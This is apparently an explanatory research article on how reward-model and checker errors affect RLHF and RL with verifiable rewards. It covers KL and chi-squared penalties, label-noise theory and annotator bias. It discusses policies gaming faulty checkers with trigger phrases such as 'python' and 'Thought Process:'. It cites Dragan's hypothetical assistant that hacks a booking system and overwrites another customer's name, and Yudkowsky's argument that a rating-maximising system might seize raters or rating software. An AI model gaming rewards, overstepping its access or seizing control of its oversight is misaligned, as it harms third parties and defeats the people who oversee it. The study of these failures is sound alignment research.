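An extra point of reward has the same effect on policy training whether it comes from error or quality. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s, and are unrelated to quality. Training then raises the average error on the policy's answers from zero to s²/β. With s = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the reward model overrates the policy's answers by 2.5 points on average.

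In this benign case, a more accurate reward model directly improves the policy. If true rewards are also normal, with standard deviation σ, then σ²/(σ² + s²) of the apparent improvement is real. That share is 50% when s equals σ and 80% when s is half of σ. The errors make training less effective but don't make the policy worse.

The amount of data also limits what any loss can achieve. The scaling law that Aouad and colleagues derived comes from a ceiling on the gain in true reward, which holds however the reward model is trained:

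σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is again the KL limit, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The formula suggests letting K grow with the logarithm of pM. Raising pM from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the ceiling by only 11%. The theory treats the rewards of different answers as independent, so it ignores much of what a reward model can learn about one answer from another. Even so, the predicted growth with M closely matched experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the ground truth.

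### When a KL penalty fails

The KL penalty in the RLHF objective is the usual safeguard against reward-model errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that how well the penalty works depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

Suppose training raises the policy's probability of giving answers with an error above t to 1/t. These answers add at least one point to its average score. The table shows the KL divergence this change requires, depending on how rare such answers were before training.

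| Starting probability of an error above t | KL at t = 100 | KL at t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) | 0.08 | 0.013 |
| e^(−t) (light-tailed) | 0.94 | 0.99 |

With heavy tails, a policy can get the same increase in average score with less and less KL divergence by giving more extreme answers less often. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies then have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence, yet earn no more true reward than the starting policy. The result is named after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

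They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward is light-tailed with no upper limit, the best policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. The normal distributions in the previous example meet these conditions.

The heavy-tailed theorem shows that bad policies exist, but training won't necessarily find them. At t = 1,000, the starting policy gives the overrated answers once in a billion attempts, so training might never sample one. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested also looked mostly light-tailed. They searched for text that one of these models, Starling 7B-alpha, would overrate. A policy that produced the best example they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 but gain only about 0.02 points in average score. They caution that errors in practice are probably not independent of quality,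 and that future reward models could have heavier tails.

Capping the scores rules out heavy tails, but it doesn't make a KL penalty safe. D scored only 5 and still came to dominate the policy's outputs.

### Limiting how much more common an answer can become

A χ² penalty is stricter than KL about rare answers because it divides by each answer's starting probability, so it becomes large when a rare answer becomes much more common. For the heavy-tailed errors in the table above, χ² rises from about 100 to about 1,000 as t grows, while KL falls.

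Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use this idea in χPO, a version of DPO with one changed line. Where DPO uses log(π/π_ref), χPO uses

π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)

This is equivalent to penalising both χ² and KL. If rewards span a range R, the best policy makes any answer at most about 1 + R/β times as likely as before, compared with up to e^(R/β) times under KL alone. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 11 and 22,000.

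Applying both penalties to the example with the overrated answer D gives these policies:

| Penalty | β | A | B | C | D | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.5 | 18% | 10% | 2% | 71% | 0.45 |
| KL | 0.85 | 33% | 40% | 16% | 11% | 1.06 |
| χ² and KL | 0.5 | 26% | 52% | 21% | 0.8% | 1.04 |
| χ² and KL | 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 0% | 4% | 1.73 |

With the KL penalty alone, the best β is about 0.85. At lower values the policy mostly gives D, and at higher values it stays too close to where it started. The combined penalty allows a much lower β, so the policy can move to A without giving D often. Huang and colleagues construct a similar four-answer case in which no β works well for DPO.

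The example favours χ² because D is so rare at the start. If the starting policy gave the overrated answer 20% of the time, a fivefold increase would make it the only answer. A χ² penalty therefore gives little protection against an error that affects common answers.

The mathematical case for χ² rests on an inequality that Huang and colleagues prove for differences between scores. In a simpler form, for the scores themselves, it is

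average error on the policy's answers ≤ ε_r · √(1 + χ²)

where ε_r is the root-mean-square error of the scores on the starting policy's answers. A better loss can lower ε_r, while the penalty limits the second factor. In the example, ε_r is 0.16. The KL policy with β = 0.5 has an average error of 3.6, which is also the most the inequality allows. For the combined penalty with β = 0.1, the inequality allows 0.43 and the actual error is 0.18.

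This inequality holds whatever caused the errors, but χPO's full guarantee is narrower. With enough comparisons, χPO does nearly as well as any policy whose answers are well represented in the data. The number of comparisons it needs depends on how well the data cover that policy, whereas DPO's depends on the worst-covered policy it could have learned. The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the compared answers come from the starting policy, scores are bounded, and the network can represent the best policy. Uniform flips violate the first assumption, so the theorem covers errors from too little data but not errors from flips, which a corrected or symmetric loss would have to handle separately.

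Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), start from a different assumption, that scores and true rewards have a correlation of ρ on the starting policy's behaviour. Measure both in standard deviations. The scores then equal ρ times the true reward plus an uncorrelated error of size √(1 − ρ²), and moving to a new policy can raise the average of that error by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²). This gives

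true gain ≥ (score gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)) / ρ

For example, if ρ is 0.8, χ² is 1 and the average score has risen by one standard deviation, the true reward has risen by at least half a standard deviation. If ρ is 0.9, the guaranteed rise is 0.63 standard deviations. For tasks with many steps, it matters that χ² covers both how often the policy reaches each situation and what it does there. The bound doesn't require Bradley–Terry labels, but using it requires knowing ρ, which can't be determined from noisy labels alone.

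The simplest way to limit how much the policy's answers change is to leave the policy as it is, generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. No answer can become more than n times as common as it was before. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, using reward models that score each step of a maths solution. Their automatic labels marked a step as correct if any of eight continuations reached the right answer, so a wrong step could pass if the model fixed it later.

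Choosing among eight solutions with a reward model trained on these labels gave an average accuracy of 71.5%. Removing the cases where a later step had fixed the mistake raised it to 74.7%, and using the reward model to replace labels that its predictions strongly contradicted raised it to 75.9%. The reward model's score for finding wrong steps rose from 30 to 57 out of 100, but the final accuracy was about the same as that of a majority vote among the eight solutions (75.8%).

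### When a program supplies the reward

On maths and programming tasks, an automatic checker can replace the reward model. It compares the final answer with a reference, or runs the policy's code against tests. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each question and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Answers with above-average rewards become more likely.

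Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of such rewards and the errors in them. Suppose a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b, regardless of anything else about the answer. The expected reward is a for a wrong answer and 1 − b for a right one. Subtracting the group average removes the constant a, so the errors only shrink the gap between right and wrong to

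J = 1 − a − b

When a and b both equal ε, J is 1 − 2ε, the same factor as for symmetric losses. In theory, learning slows as J falls, stops when J reaches zero and reverses when J is negative.

Some models tolerate a lot of this noise. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, even though J was higher.

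Other researchers had reported that training a model on only wrong reference answers could work almost as well as training it on correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026) examined the data behind this claim in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found that at least 16.4% of the "wrong" answers, which came from a language model, were correct. Some had been marked wrong because the question had several valid answers, and others because the checker failed to recognise an equivalent form.

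After removing these, Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only wrong reference answers. Its accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than after training on correct ones, and no better than after rewarding it only for putting its answer in a box. Training on random numbers as reference answers left it less accurate than before training. GRPO may contribute to this because it subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in 16 matches the reference, that answer gets a weight of 3.9, compared with 1 when half of them match. A rare match with a wrong reference therefore has a large effect, whereas a redescending loss would reduce it.

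"Destructive" is a fair description when every label is wrong, but with 10% wrong labels, scores fell by only 1.5 points. Human errors also did substantial damage when they were common. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found and corrected errors in 62% of them. Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

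Zhu and Kang also tested five modified versions of GRPO with 50% wrong labels. None beat plain GRPO by more than two points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than a model trained on clean data. One of the five was a forward correction that used the true noise rates, so poor estimates of those rates can't explain its failure. The correction assumes that errors are random, but these wrong labels depended on the question and were answers the model already tended to give. The model received more than twice as much reward when trained on them as when trained on correct answers, because it could mostly repeat its own mistakes.

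### Errors the policy can exploit

Gupta and Joshi argue that the type of error explains most of the disagreement between these studies. Random errors mainly slow learning. Wrong reference answers lower accuracy gradually, and the policy can't make them more common. The most dangerous errors reward some feature the policy can learn to produce.

In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a checker that accepted any answer containing "python" lowered the policy's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. Accepting any answer that opened with "Certainly" left accuracy at 64.3%. When the trigger phrase worked only half the time, the policy didn't learn to use it because the gain was too small. With a language model as the judge, 94% of another policy's outputs were "Thought Process:".

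A policy can exploit a checker's error only if it sometimes produces the output that triggers it, so a low initial error rate does not guarantee that the checker is safe. A checker can also have many errors that do little harm. In a programming experiment, weak tests accepted incorrect code and raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on a separate evaluation barely changed.

### How accurate does a judge need to be?

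In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained one 3-billion-parameter model with five different judges. Gupta and Joshi, citing these results, report that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the model worse than it was before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it.

| Checker | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% |
| math-verify (fixed rules) | 67.0% |
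| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% |

No checker had an accuracy between 81.1% and 92.0%, so the experiment can't show at what accuracy a checker starts to help rather than harm. The two figures are best read as results for particular checkers, not as thresholds. Yan and colleagues say only that weaker checkers "may even degrade the model's capability".

An accuracy of 81% would not by itself be a reason to expect harm. Half the answers in the benchmark are correct, so 81% accuracy gives a J of 0.62. If the errors were random, they should only slow learning, and Qwen2.5-7B learned well in Lv and colleagues' test with a J of just 0.2. Yan and colleagues attribute the harm to bias in the rewards, which fits the distinction between random and exploitable errors.

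Overall accuracy can also hide differences between tasks. The fixed rules of math-verify correctly graded 86% of numerical answers but only 52% of written ones, so they would score much higher on a test of numerical problems than on a mixed one.

A checker's accuracy can also change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without reference answers, correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. A checker that works at the start may therefore need to be retested on the policy's later answers.

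Improving the checker has helped more reliably than correcting the training formula. No study in the review had tested such corrections against exploitable errors. In one experiment, researchers found short texts that fooled a judge and trained the judge to reject them. This prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge, but a new search still found texts that fooled the improved version 9% to 31% of the time. Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker for some training steps. Using it every tenth step let a stalled policy recover, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

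## What if the supervisor's mistakes are systematic?

If most annotators prefer the wrong answer on some recognisable kind of example, no loss can correct the error from their labels alone, because the same labels could equally reflect a genuine preference. Correcting it requires other information, such as what a model learned in pretraining, a few expert labels, or an understanding of why annotators go wrong. Conversely, a loss that treats uncommon labels as slips can erase a minority opinion that isn't mistaken.

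### Why a loss can't overrule the majority

A training loss depends only on the model's scores and the recorded labels. With enough data, a flexible model trained with any of the usual losses gives the highest score to the answer that most labels favour. If most labels favour the wrong answer on some kind of example that the model can recognise, the model will therefore give the wrong answer the highest score on examples of that kind.

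Suppose annotators compare a confident, false answer with a hedged, true one and choose the false one 70% of the time. The table shows the probability that a flexible model gives the false answer after training.

| Loss | Probability of the false answer |
|---|---|
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Log loss | 0.70 |
| Unbiased or forward correction, ε = 0.2 | 0.83 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 0.94 |
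| Sigmoid | approaches 1 |

When systematic mistakes make 70% of the labels wrong, losses that are good at tolerating random flips make the model more confident in the false answer, because they give less weight to the 30% of labels that are right.

Collecting more labels makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each label is wrong 70% of the time, the majority of 11 independent labels is wrong 92% of the time, and the majority of 101 is wrong more than 99.99% of the time.

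A loss that favours the minority answer would reverse the many preferences that annotators get right along with the mistaken ones, because it applies the same formula to every comparison.

Correcting for the average error rate makes the problem worse. Suppose these comparisons are 5% of the dataset and annotators err on 15% of the rest. The average error rate is then about 18%, which looks ordinary. Applying the unbiased or forward correction with that rate raises the probability of the false answer from 0.70 to 0.81.

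### Why labels don't determine the error rate

The same corrections would work if someone knew that the flip rate on these comparisons was 70%. The earlier formula, (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε), then gives (0.7 − 0.7) / (1 − 1.4) = 0, so the model would learn that the false answer is never better.

The labels don't supply that figure. If the confident answer is truly better in a share p of these comparisons, annotators choose it in a share (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). That is one equation with two unknowns, and every row of this table gives 70%:

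| How often the confident answer is better | Flip rate | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | Annotators often slip |
| 90% | 25% | Annotators slip a little less often |
| 70% | 0% | Annotators make no mistakes |
| 0% | 70% | The confident tone misleads most annotators |

*Convex and Non-convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels* (2019) states the general result that different pairs of true probability and error rate produce the same observed labels, so neither can be recovered. Assuming that every flip rate is below ½ rules out the last row, but only by assuming that the systematic error in that row doesn't occur.

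According to *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026), annotators' error rates cannot be determined without further assumptions, even if they depend only on the clean label. A common assumption is that the data contain anchor points, which are examples whose clean label is certain. If annotators err equally often on all examples with the same clean label, anchor points for that label are enough to estimate the error rate for all of them. But if the rate varies from example to example, an anchor point gives only the rate for that example.

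*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) shows that when errors can depend on the example in any way, no method that uses only noisy labels can guarantee an error rate below a constant proportional to the average noise rate, however much data it has. Anchor points don't remove this limit.

They also proved that ordinary training, with no allowance for noise, comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. *Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion. Both results describe the worst case over all possible patterns of error, so a method that uses correct knowledge about the errors can still do better. The guarantee is also loose. Even if the flip rates for the two labels never add up to more than 10%, it allows ordinary training to have an error rate 30 percentage points higher than training on clean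 labels.

Most theory for tolerant losses avoids these limits by assuming that errors don't depend on content. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports a statistical test that rejected this assumption for Clothing1M, a large collection of clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors.

### What information can settle the question?

A model can learn a systematic error only if it can recognise the examples on which annotators make it. A reward model that couldn't detect a confident tone would treat false, confident answers like any others. Annotators choose the better answer 82% of the time over the whole dataset, so the model would usually learn to prefer the true answer. Developers can sometimes hide the relevant feature from the model. If they strip the links from replies before the reward model reads them, it can't learn to favour dead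 links, but it also can't learn to favour working ones.

Pretraining is another source of information. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, strong students often disagreed with their weak teachers. A tolerant loss can help preserve what the model learned in pretraining. If the model starts out preferring the true answer by a margin of 4, the 70:30 labels pull it towards the false one about 97 times as hard under log loss as under the sigmoid loss. A short run with the sigmoid loss would leave the correct preference almost intact, but it would not help a model that already favoured confident answers.

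Expert labels help most when the experts know which comparisons to check. Suppose they re-label 20 comparisons between a confident answer and a hedged one where the annotators' choice looks doubtful. If the flip rate on such comparisons is 70%, the experts have a 98% chance of reversing at least half of the labels. If it is 15%, the chance is about 1 in 4,000. A random sample would need about 400 comparisons to include 20 of this kind, since they make up 5% of the data. *CleanRM* uses expert labels in this way to estimate error rates that vary between replies.

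Collecting several labels for each example also narrows the possibilities. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) shows that 2C − 1 labels per example are enough when there are C possible answers, or three for a two-way comparison. *InstanT* (2023) also arrives at three, using a different theorem. But these results don't determine which answer is which. Suppose reply a is better in 40% of similar comparisons and each annotator errs 20% of the time. Three votes per comparison would show the same pattern if a were better in 60% of them and each annotator erred 80% of the time. To choose between these explanations, we have to assume that annotators are usually right.

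Most datasets have only one label per example, so *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* gets extra labels from similar examples. This doesn't help when annotators share a bias. For example, if one annotator mislabels a reply with dead links, the annotators of similar replies have probably made the same mistake.

*Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) proposes recording how reliable each label is. Without such scores, a method has to estimate a function of the input for every pair of true and recorded labels, rather than the one number per pair that content-independent noise requires. The scores help if they are lower for mistaken labels. People misled by a confident answer may be sure of their choice, so using their confidence ratings could make the problem worse.

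Knowing the cause of an error can be more useful than having more labels. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) divides each example into a part that determines the clean label and a part that contributes to mistakes, and proves that the error rates are identifiable if a method can recover the second part.

Suppose a true answer adds 1 to the log-odds that an annotator will choose it, and a confident tone adds 1.85. Annotators then choose a confident false answer over a hedged true one 70% of the time, but when both answers have the same tone, they choose the true one 73% of the time. With enough comparisons of both kinds, a reward model can estimate the effects of truth and tone separately, and developers can then set the effect of tone to zero. Developers have to judge for themselves that tone shouldn't matter, because the labels only show how much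 it matters to annotators.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes a similar change to the Bradley–Terry model. It adjusts the predicted choice for how well an annotator's feedback is expected to match their true preferences, given what they know and can judge.

### Yudkowsky's claim and the replies to it

In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best prediction of their ratings includes those errors. A system that learned the ratings faithfully would give high scores to whatever fools the raters. Yudkowsky says that if the system also maximised those scores perfectly, it would kill the raters.

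The claim about learning follows from the majority argument. The claim about killing also requires that the ratings be badly wrong somewhere and that the system find and pursue those cases. The overrated answer D in the previous section is a small example of both.

One reply is that neural networks can tolerate very large numbers of wrong labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled copies of each correctly labelled handwritten digit. The correct digit then made up 10.9% of the labels and each wrong digit 9.9%, yet a network reached 91% accuracy on new images. The network needed more clean labels as the noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed about 2,000 with 10 random labels per clean one, and about 10,000 with 50.

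Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that, with unlimited data, some kinds of network become as accurate as possible despite uniform flips. This holds up to the same flip rate as for symmetric losses, which is 90% for ten classes. They conclude that such networks need no special protection against this kind of noise.

Rolnick and colleagues also tested systematic errors. They used 20 noisy labels per clean one and made some wrong digits more common than others, including digits that networks often confuse with the correct one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong digit was nearly as common as the correct one. A systematic error can therefore be harmless to a classifier that reports only its top answer. But in every test the correct digit was at least as common as any other, so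 the experiment doesn't cover cases where most raters make the same error.

Chatbots also often sample from their probabilities instead of always giving the most likely answer. If 20% of the labels for the digit 1 were "7", a model trained with log loss that sampled its answers would output "7" for about 20% of the 1s it was shown.

In the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant asks why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction would be catastrophic. The other agrees that a small error everywhere would be acceptable, but argues that human ratings are extremely far from what people want in some situations. For example, queues might take up 95% of a day at a theme park but only 30% of what a visitor remembers, so a park designed to maximise remembered enjoyment could be tedious to visit.

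The first participant suggests that a trillion varied examples might specify a concept such as happiness well enough. The reply is that a model may well learn the concept, but whenever happiness and ratings differ during training, it gets more reward by pursuing the ratings. A strong system might then take control of the raters or of the software that records their ratings.

The first participant objects that training could instill simpler rules, such as not hurting people, before the model understands the rating process in detail, and that those rules might last. The majority argument doesn't settle this, because it covers only where unlimited training ends, not how a model gets there. The second participant adds that Yudkowsky's claim applies only to a system that optimises hard for ratings, which training may or may not produce.

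Dragan (2024) points out in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* that today's models may know people would disapprove of an action, but training rewards them for the feedback people actually give. Suppose someone asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant, and it hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up. This mistake comes from missing information, so showing the user what the assistant did would help more than a different loss. Dragan thinks asking the model what people want is a promising alternative to relying on such feedback, but notes that small changes in wording can still reverse a model's answer to a moral question.

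### Tests with patterned errors

Xu and colleagues' FA-DPO applies forward correction to DPO with a separate flip rate, ε_x, for each pair. A logistic formula estimates ε_x from the replies' lengths, their probabilities under the model, and the size of the margin between the replies. At a margin of zero, a label has a gradient weight of 0.30 if ε_x is 0.2, zero if it is 0.5, and −0.20 if it is 0.7. The method can therefore reverse a label that is more likely wrong than right according to the estimate, which a symmetric loss can't do.

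Two theorems support FA-DPO. One shows that training recovers the clean preferences if the flip rates are correct, and the other shows that it recovers the flip rates if the model already predicts the clean preferences. Neither shows that training will recover both the preferences and the flip rates when it starts without either.

To test the method, Xu and colleagues flipped the label of every pair to which a randomly initialised logistic formula gave a probability above 0.8, so pairs with certain features always had the wrong label. The table shows how often the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B ranked replies correctly on clean test data.

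| Method | UltraFeedback, no added flips | 20% | 40% | Golden HH, no added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% | 98.9% | 83.5% | 58.6% |
| ROPO | 70.8% | 58.9% | 54.1% | 98.8% | 82.9% | 62.0% |
| Conservative DPO | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% | 99.2% | 82.5% | 60.9% |
| Robust DPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% | 96.8% | 87.8% | 56.8% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% | 99.6% | 98.1% | 98.8% |

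On Golden HH, the accuracy of the first four methods drops to roughly the share of labels that were still correct. The majority argument implies this result for a model that learns the reversed preference wherever annotators are always wrong. The dataset itself isn't the obstacle, because when Fujisawa and colleagues flipped labels at random on Golden HH, their tolerant loss identified the flipped ones almost perfectly.

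FA-DPO's success shows how much a correct assumption about the errors helps. The experiments flipped labels using a logistic formula, and FA-DPO fits a formula of the same type. When Xu and colleagues gave it only the length features, to imitate incomplete knowledge of the cause, its estimates still had a correlation of 0.94 with the true flip probabilities. The gains carried over to Llama-3.1-8B, which reached 78.9% accuracy on UltraFeedback with FA-DPO and 65.0% with DPO when 40% of labels were flipped.

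The method also depends on the model learning something correct before it estimates the flips. On Golden HH with 20% flips, adding a warm-up stage for the flip estimates raised accuracy from 77–85% to 97–99%, depending on how often training alternated between the two parts.

Real biases may not fit FA-DPO's formula for flip rates. An annotator who favours longer replies errs only when the shorter one is better, but FA-DPO's length features are the same whichever reply the annotator chose. If two pairs of replies have the same lengths, the method would therefore give a correct choice of the longer reply the same flip rate as a mistaken one, unless its other features distinguished them. On the original UltraFeedback labels, where the errors are natural, FA-DPO ranked replies more accurately than DPO, but the two methods' answers won about equally often (66.9% and 67.0%).

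Cho, Kim and Kim tested Dr. DPO with length-dependent flips that always made the shorter reply appear better, and it fell behind ordinary DPO. A likely reason is that once the model has learned to prefer short replies, correct labels favoring long ones look like outliers, and Dr. DPO gives outliers little weight. GAPO declined more gradually and stayed ahead of the others. It gives less weight to pairs with unstable margins, which included a disproportionate share of the flipped pairs. That is useful, but a widely shared bias won't necessarily produce unstable margins.

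Some regular errors are harmless because a model has parameters that can absorb them. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, train reward models on graded labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Their losses learn the scores together with the thresholds that separate one grade from the next. In one version, the probability of a grade is

σ(upper threshold − margin) − σ(lower threshold − margin)

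If annotators habitually exaggerate and record every "slightly better" as "better", the thresholds can shift to match, leaving the scores unchanged. An older method fixes the target margins in advance, for example at 1 for "slightly better" and 2 for "better", so the same exaggeration would inflate the scores.

Shifting the thresholds cannot compensate for random mistakes, which make the grades harder to tell apart. It also cannot compensate for a bias towards particular content. For example, if annotators exaggerate only when an answer sounds confident, training raises the scores of confident answers.

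### When the minority isn't mistaken

A 70:30 split can also arise when annotators make no mistakes but have different tastes. Suppose 70% like detailed answers and 30% like short ones. A model trained with log loss learns a probability of 0.70 that the detailed answer is preferred, but the sigmoid loss pushes this probability towards 1, as it does with the false answer. Estimating each annotator's reliability can make this worse. *RE-PO*, for example, would tend to rate people who consistently prefer short answers as unreliable.

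Policy training can then remove what is left of the minority view, a problem known as preference collapse. Suppose 60% of people prefer a gold necklace and 40% prefer a silver one, and the starting policy recommends each equally often. Log loss gives gold a margin of 0.41 over silver. Under the RLHF objective, the odds of recommending gold become 1.5^(1/β), so the policy recommends it 60% of the time when β = 1, 69% when β = 0.5 and 98% when β = 0.1. If a sigmoid loss has pushed the margin to 4, the policy recommends gold 98% of the time even when β = 1.

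One remedy is to replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight 1. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r, which reproduces the 60:40 split whatever the starting policy preferred. However, the policy is no longer penalized for drifting from its original, fluent writing.

Matching the split doesn't necessarily serve people better either. If the policy recommends gold to a random 60% of users, only 52% of all users get the recommendation they prefer (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), whereas always recommending gold would satisfy 60%.

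Doing better requires knowing who prefers what, so other proposed methods learn separate scores for individuals or groups. Suppose some people prefer gold by a margin of 2 and the rest prefer silver by the same margin. A single reward model would learn a margin of only 0.31 for gold, which makes strong preferences look like a weak one. Separate scores preserve both preferences, and the policy can then ask the user which they prefer or offer both options.

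Repeated judgments can help distinguish taste from carelessness. If everyone chooses the short answer at random 30% of the time, a person shown two similar pairs of answers will choose the same way both times in 58% of cases. If instead 30% of people always prefer short answers and the rest always prefer long ones, everyone will be consistent. But a group that always prefers replies with dead links will be consistent too, and whether to treat its preference as an error depends on what the developers want the links to do.
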